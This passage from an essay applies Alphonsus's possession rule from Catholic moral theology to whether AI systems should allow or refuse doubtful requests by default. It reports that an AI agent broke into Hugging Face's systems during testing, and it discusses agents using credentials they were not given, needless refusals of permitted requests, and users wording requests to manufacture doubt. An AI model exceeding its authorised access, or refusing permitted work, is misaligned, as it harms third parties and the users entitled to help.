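### The argument from numbers

Probabilists also appealed to the number of theologians on their side. According to Harty, the vast majority of those who wrote in the nineteenth century accepted probabilism. Equiprobabilists replied that the theologians' authority carries no weight once their arguments have failed.

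The figures are weaker than they look, because the majority view changed over time. The Jesuit Anthony Terill wrote in the seventeenth century that Catholic theologians of every school had been probabilists until 1638. Harty names a few exceptions but accepts that the great majority were. Soon afterwards many changed sides. In 1656 a general chapter of the Dominicans urged its members to adopt probabiliorism. The French clergy accepted the same system in 1700, and in 1762 the Franciscans ordered their members to follow it. A count made at the time of Alphonsus's new dissertation would have shown a much smaller majority for probabilism, if any.

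These decisions also cast doubt on whether theologians in the same order reached their opinions independently. Probabilists themselves held that five or six theologians make an opinion solidly probable only if each reached it independently. But a Franciscan who taught probabiliorism after 1762 was obeying a command, Oliva had refused to publish González, and Mauron expected Redemptorists to defend their founder. When members of a religious order all give the same answer, they may add little to the testimony of the superior who decided it. This weakens the probabilists' majority, but it weakens the equiprobabilists' list of supporters just as much, since the best known of those supporters in the nineteenth century were Redemptorists.

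The number of theologians who accept a system has no bearing on what Alphonsus meant. The system most of them accept may be the safer one to follow, but he was free to disagree with them.

### How later historians judge the dispute

Historians have given little support to Ballerini's strongest claim. Orlandi, who thinks the recovered letters favour the Redemptorists, belongs to the order himself, but his view fits the corrections of 1765, which Ballerini would have to explain away. Chiovaro, another Redemptorist, accepts that Alphonsus gave his system a misleading name under pressure but holds that he kept its content, whereas Ballerini held that the content itself was for show.

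The milder Jesuit account has lasted better. In 1911 Harty saw little practical difference between moderate probabilists and equiprobabilists on whether a law exists. Guerber, himself a Jesuit, wrote in 1956 that scholars still disagreed about the exact relation between pure probabilism and Alphonsus's system, but he did not think this mattered much for his own subject, the decline of rigorism in France. Jesuits at Avignon had printed translations of Italian probabilists while other French clergy were promoting Alphonsus, and both groups helped to drive out rigorism.

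Orlandi's *La recezione della dottrina morale di S. Alfonso Maria de Liguori* (1997) likewise describes the main change in Italy as a turn from rigorism to a milder practice between 1820 and 1850. Priests trained in the older way had often refused or postponed absolution. Ordinary Catholics would have noticed the change in the confessional long before any difference between two systems that both allowed absolution.

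## Using the possession rule to choose whether an AI allows or refuses by default

An AI system often cannot tell whether a rule forbids what a user has asked it to do, so its developers have to decide beforehand how it will act in such cases. Alphonsus meant his method for people who must act in the same kind of doubt. No published work seems to apply equiprobabilism or the possession rule to AI, so the comparison that follows is untested.

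The closest published works link AI to casuistry in general, through its habit of reasoning from particular cases. *Case Repositories* (2023), a paper on guiding AI systems with collections of judged cases, lists the casuists among its forerunners but adds that modern scholars rejected their approach as open to manipulation. *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality* (2023) names AI ethics as a field where casuistry is still popular.

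### Default-allow and default-refuse

Under default-allow, a system in doubt does what the user asks. Under default-refuse, it declines.

Computer security has long favoured refusing by default. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" among their principles for protecting information in computers. Under this principle, a system should open a file only to people who have permission, instead of to everyone except those on a list of exclusions. They reasoned that if an administrator forgets to grant a permission, the person who needs the file will complain, but if he forgets an exclusion, an intruder can get in and perhaps nobody will notice.

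This argument does not depend on who held what beforehand. It also concerns a simpler problem, because a file system only has to check whether a permission is on record. An AI system has to deal with missing permissions and also with conflicting evidence, which is what the possession rule is meant for.

OpenAI publishes its intended defaults in a document called the Model Spec. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024), the company wrote that, subject to its rules, it "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to users and to developers who build on its models. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), it said that it meant the new version to cover every reason its models should refuse. A complete list of reasons for refusing amounts to default-allow, since a model may do whatever is not on the list. But a model can still doubt whether a request falls under something on it.

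OpenAI revised the Spec again in October 2026, organising it around five values that begin with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI wants a model to understand what the company, developers and users intend, rather than obey them literally, and to use judgement where that understanding is incomplete. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the document. The Spec is therefore stronger evidence of the defaults OpenAI wants than of how its models behave.

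The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models. The possession rule applies only where someone can doubt whether a definite rule exists or has ended, so it suits OpenAI's approach better. Anthropic's emphasis is closer to Grisez, who thought that a good person still has to ask why she is acting when no norm forbids the act.

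*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes something close to refusing by default. A system would prefer plans that people have used and approved before, or plans that it is highly confident are permissible. If it had neither, it would choose a clearly permissible alternative, do nothing where that is safe, or ask a human for help. One way to build such a system is to have it prefer the interpretation of people's rights that forbids more. That is close to tutiorism, except that the system can ask before it acts.

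### A request that a rule may forbid

In an example from OpenAI, a shopkeeper asks an AI system which shoplifting methods she should look out for. OpenAI's ideal response lists common methods, while its example of a poor response is a bare refusal. Suppose one of the system's rules forbids helping people steal. The rule certainly exists, but there may be doubt about whether it covers a request from someone trying to prevent theft.

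Connell treats doubt about whether a law covers a case as doubt about whether the law exists, so liberty has possession. By the same reasoning, an AI system that is unsure whether a rule covers a user's request should answer unless the arguments that it does are notably stronger than the arguments that it doesn't.

The liberty belongs to the shopkeeper. She was free to learn about shoplifting before anybody wrote rules for AI systems, but that freedom does not entitle her to anyone's help. A retired store detective, for example, wrongs nobody by declining to advise her. She has a claim on the system's help only because OpenAI has delegated to users and developers the decisions that its rules leave open. If a developer has limited the system to, say, questions about stock control, the developer has kept part of what OpenAI delegated, and the user never possessed it.

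The system may also doubt whether she owns a shop, since a thief could send the same message. Her honesty is a doubtful fact, and the system should weigh it with the rest of the evidence before it applies the possession rule. This doubt matters little here, because a thief would learn hardly anything from a list that shops give to their own staff.

### Access that nobody may have given

A bakery asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software, to compare flour prices. The agent finds a password for a mill's ordering system in a shared folder. One email suggests that the mill gave the bakery access, and an equally credible one suggests that the mill gave the password to a former employee for a single order.

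The mill has possession because it controlled its system before it had any dealings with the bakery. Anyone who says that the mill granted access is claiming that something changed and has to prove it, like a debtor who says that he has already paid. Without that proof, the agent must stay out. If it considered only its own liberty, it might conclude that it could log in because no rule certainly forbids it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle also requires the agent to stay out.

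Vázquez could have accepted this use of the possession rule, because it concerns rival claims to property, but the rule is still too weak here. If the evidence favoured a grant of access by 75 to 25, the excess would be notable and Alphonsus's margin would let the agent log in. But his method does not cover acts that risk another person's established rights. The agent can ask the mill, and should do so even when the evidence for access is much stronger.

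In 2026 AI agents exceeded what people had authorised. CNA mentions OpenAI's disclosure that one broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. According to thezvi, the October Spec contains a new instruction that a model should not get round restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. For example, if the bakery's agent may not log in to the mill's system, it may not have another program log in for it.

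The same update made the control of side effects, the unintended results of an agent's work, a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. OpenAI had previously made it a root-level principle, which neither users nor developers can override. thezvi regrets the change but reports a Claude model's assessment that it makes no practical difference.

Whether the change is reasonable depends partly on who holds the thing at risk. The bakery's owner may tell the agent not to worry about disturbing her own files, but she cannot give up the mill's claim that nobody should disturb its records. OpenAI's root-level rules, which thezvi describes as emphasising private personal information and applicable laws, still protect some third parties. But an agent can inconvenience a mill without breaking a law or exposing private information, and the possession rule would not let the bakery waive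 the mill's protection against that.

### A restriction that the user says is gone

In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a model to tutor a school student in mathematics by giving hints, without revealing the answer or the full solution. Suppose the student says that his teacher has lifted the restriction. The restriction certainly applied when the lesson began, and the only doubt is whether it has ended. It therefore has possession, and the student has to show that it has been lifted.

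Suppose, as before, that a lead of 20 points out of 100 counts as notable. If the tutor has only the student's word, the balance might be 70 to 30 for the restriction, which then binds even without the possession rule. Next, the tutor finds from the app's calendar that the homework was due yesterday, and the balance moves to 55 to 45 for the student. A lead of 10 is too small to overcome the restriction's possession, so the tutor still gives only hints. Finally, the tutor finds a note in which the teacher releases the solutions after the due date. The balance is now 80 to 20 for the student, a lead of 60, and the tutor may show him the answer.

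If the tutor instead doubted whether the developer had ever set the restriction, perhaps because part of the instructions was unreadable, it could give the answer at 45 to 55.

It makes sense to require notably stronger evidence that a restriction has ended than that it still holds, because the student gains by claiming it has ended and can repeat the claim as often as he likes. If each repetition added a little weight, he would eventually pass any margin. The tutor should therefore count the claim only once, much as probabilists gave no weight to authors who merely collected other people's opinions.

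The tutor is more like a judge than a penitent is, because it can weigh the student's wish for the answer against the developer's wish that he work for it, and it has no stake in the result. It will be a poor judge if training has made it too eager to please the student. According to Infobae, OpenAI recognises a related danger and says that a model should not infer that a user wants a particular slant merely from what it thinks she would like to hear.

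Sometimes the person who set a restriction wants it lifted. thezvi describes a user who tells a model not to let her order sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a lava cake "even though I told you not to", the model should order it. If she only asks for a lava cake, it should check with her first. The restriction therefore stays in force until she clearly withdraws it. Under OpenAI's rule, she can release herself, whereas the schoolmaster had to ask his bishop. thezvi thinks users should be able to bind themselves more tightly than this.

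OpenAI also varies how much evidence is needed to displace a default. Only an explicit instruction from the user can displace a user-level principle, but context alone can displace a guideline. Alphonsus, by contrast, used the same margin for grave laws and trivial ones.

### A permission that may have lapsed

In March a woman tells her agent that it may pay invoices from her bank account while she is abroad. When an invoice arrives in June, a calendar entry suggests that she has come home, but an equally credible message suggests that she has extended her trip.

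The agent's doubt is about whether the permission has ended, by the same test that distinguished the traveller's doubt from the painter's. The permission certainly existed, so it seems to have possession, and the agent may pay. The reasoning that kept the student's restriction in force supports acting in this case.

That result would be dangerous as a general policy. People grant permissions for a particular task and forget to withdraw them, so an agent that assumed each permission still held would gradually acquire more power than anyone intended.

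Roman law gives a reason to reject the result while keeping the possession rule. In a dispute over land, Justinian's *Institutes* protect the present possessor unless he got possession from his opponent by force, stealth or permission. A man who works a field because its owner lets him cannot use his possession against her. The agent likewise has access to the account only by the woman's permission, so it cannot use that access against her. She possesses the money throughout, and the agent must ask her before paying.

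This differs from the case of the tenant whose lease may have run out. The owner had committed to a term, and the tenant could hold her to it. The woman made no such commitment to her agent and can withdraw the permission whenever she likes.

The licence argument also applies to a doubt about the terms. Suppose she had said only "pay my invoices", and the agent doubts whether she meant her permission to last until June. Even without the licence argument, the permission would not have possession, because it never certainly covered June.

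Doing nothing can also be harmful. If the invoice is for her electricity and the supplier will cut her off tomorrow, the agent cannot treat non-payment as the safe course. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* allows for this by recommending inaction only where it is safe. If the agent cannot reach her in time, it needs to consider what she would probably want and how much each mistake would harm her. The possession rule does not help with either.

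### Whether an AI system has a prior liberty

People were free before the Church commanded a particular fast, but an AI product has no such earlier freedom, because its developer decides what it may do. According to Infobae, OpenAI sets the outer limits for its models, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users guide the model within the limits developers set. Patuzzi's claim that law came before liberty was hard to establish for human beings, but it is nearly true of a commercial AI system.

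It is difficult to use the possession rule to choose a default, because deciding who has possession already means choosing the default. If a company lets its AI do whatever its rules do not forbid, users have possession when a rule is doubtful. If it lets the AI do only what people have approved, the restriction has possession.

She can partly avoid the circle by looking at who held what before the AI existed. The mill controlled its ordering system, the woman controlled her bank account, and the shopkeeper was free to read about theft. These facts do not depend on the company's rules. They support refusing to enter the mill's ordering system and give some reason to answer the shopkeeper, although her freedom to read did not include a right to the AI's help.

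The possession rule is less useful when AI makes something possible for the first time. Suppose a man asks a system to search thousands of hours of public street footage and work out his neighbour's daily routine. He was always free to watch any of the footage, but the neighbour could rely on nobody having the time to watch it all. The man can claim prior possession of his freedom to use the footage, and the neighbour can claim prior possession of privacy, so the rule doesn't settle whose claim should prevail.

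### What a mistake would cost

The possession rule doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a system is unsure whether a rule forbids each of two requests, and in both cases the arguments are weighted 45 for a prohibition and 55 against. One user wants a rude limerick about his boss, and the other wants to silence a chemical alarm at a public swimming pool for the afternoon. The possession rule alone would allow the system to help with both.

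*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) discusses maximising expected choiceworthiness, a method that does take the stakes into account. A person assigns a probability to each moral view, multiplies it by how strongly that view favours or opposes an act, and adds the results. Applying this to the two requests means treating the weights as probabilities, which Alphonsus did not intend. Suppose that helping with either request is worth 1 if it is permissible. If writing the limerick is worth −1 when it is wrong, the total is 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10, and the system should write it. If silencing the alarm is worth −20 when it is wrong, the total is 0.55 − 9, or −8.45, and the system should refuse.

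An equiprobabilist can answer that Alphonsus's method never covered the alarm, because using it there would put the swimmers' rights at risk. That is correct, but it greatly limits the method's use for AI. The convalescent's breakfast affects hardly anyone else, whereas many of the doubtful requests that AI companies worry about could injure a third party. Once the designer sets those requests aside, she can use the possession rule mainly where the user alone bears the risk or where a mistake would be minor.

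A related problem is that the method is meant to give a person a clear conscience, but the swimmers need a working alarm. If someone switches it off, having reasoned blamelessly first does not help the swimmers. Baptism with rose-water raised the same difficulty.

Comparing stakes is hard because people who disagree about morality will also disagree about the numbers. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* cites the philosopher Kyle Bogosian's point that moral disagreement hampers cooperation among engineers, policymakers and philosophers. These groups might agree more easily that the mill controlled its system first, which is an advantage of the possession rule in low-stakes disputes over access.

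The convalescent had to eat breakfast or go without, but an AI system can also ask a question or give part of an answer. In *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025), the system gives a full answer with a disclaimer when its uncertainty is low, a partial answer with a reference to an authority when it is medium, and a warning when it is high. A partial answer resembles the tailor's payment of half a doubtful debt. It works only when partial help is useful and the reduced risk is tolerable, so it can't settle a case like silencing a pool alarm, which can't be partly done.

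Asking the user is usually better than relying on possession, since a person should inquire before using a reflex principle. Asking does not help when the doubt is about the user's honesty. Frequent questions also train people to approve things without reading them, so a system that asks about everything may end up with permissions that nobody really considered.

### One setting for millions of requests

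The convalescent decides for herself on one morning, whereas a company that sets a default decides for everyone who will send a similar request. The company can therefore continue to inquire by examining a sample of those requests.

Suppose reviewers study 1,000 requests that the system could not classify and find that 990 were harmless and 10 were not. The system still cannot tell which kind the next request is, but the company now knows roughly what will happen under each default. If two million such requests arrive in a month, the system will assist with about 20,000 it should have refused under default-allow, or refuse about 1,980,000 it should have assisted with under default-refuse. If the requests are for shoplifting lists, default-allow seems clearly better. If each harmful request could lead to a death, default-refuse would be better, even with the same proportions. The company has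 to compare the harms, and asking whether liberty or the rule came first doesn't help it do that.

If users also learn that a system allows any request when it doubts that a rule covers it, some will word their requests to create that doubt. A penitent who did this would be deceiving herself, and her inquiry would not be honest, whereas a user deceives only the system and can share the successful wording with thousands of others. Allowing by default is therefore less secure for a system than it was for Alphonsus's penitents, even where the arguments in a single honest case are the same.

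Mistakes in weighing arguments spread in a similar way. When a confessor misjudged a question, his penitents could sometimes get a different answer in the next parish, but if a widely used model gives too much weight to the arguments for a restriction, everyone who relies on it gets the same needless refusal.

Saltzer and Schroeder's concern about unnoticed mistakes is more useful to the company here. The shopkeeper knows at once that the system has refused her and can complain, whereas the mill may never learn that an agent used its password. When a wrong permission would harm someone who is absent and unlikely to find out, the company has a reason to refuse by default, whoever had possession.
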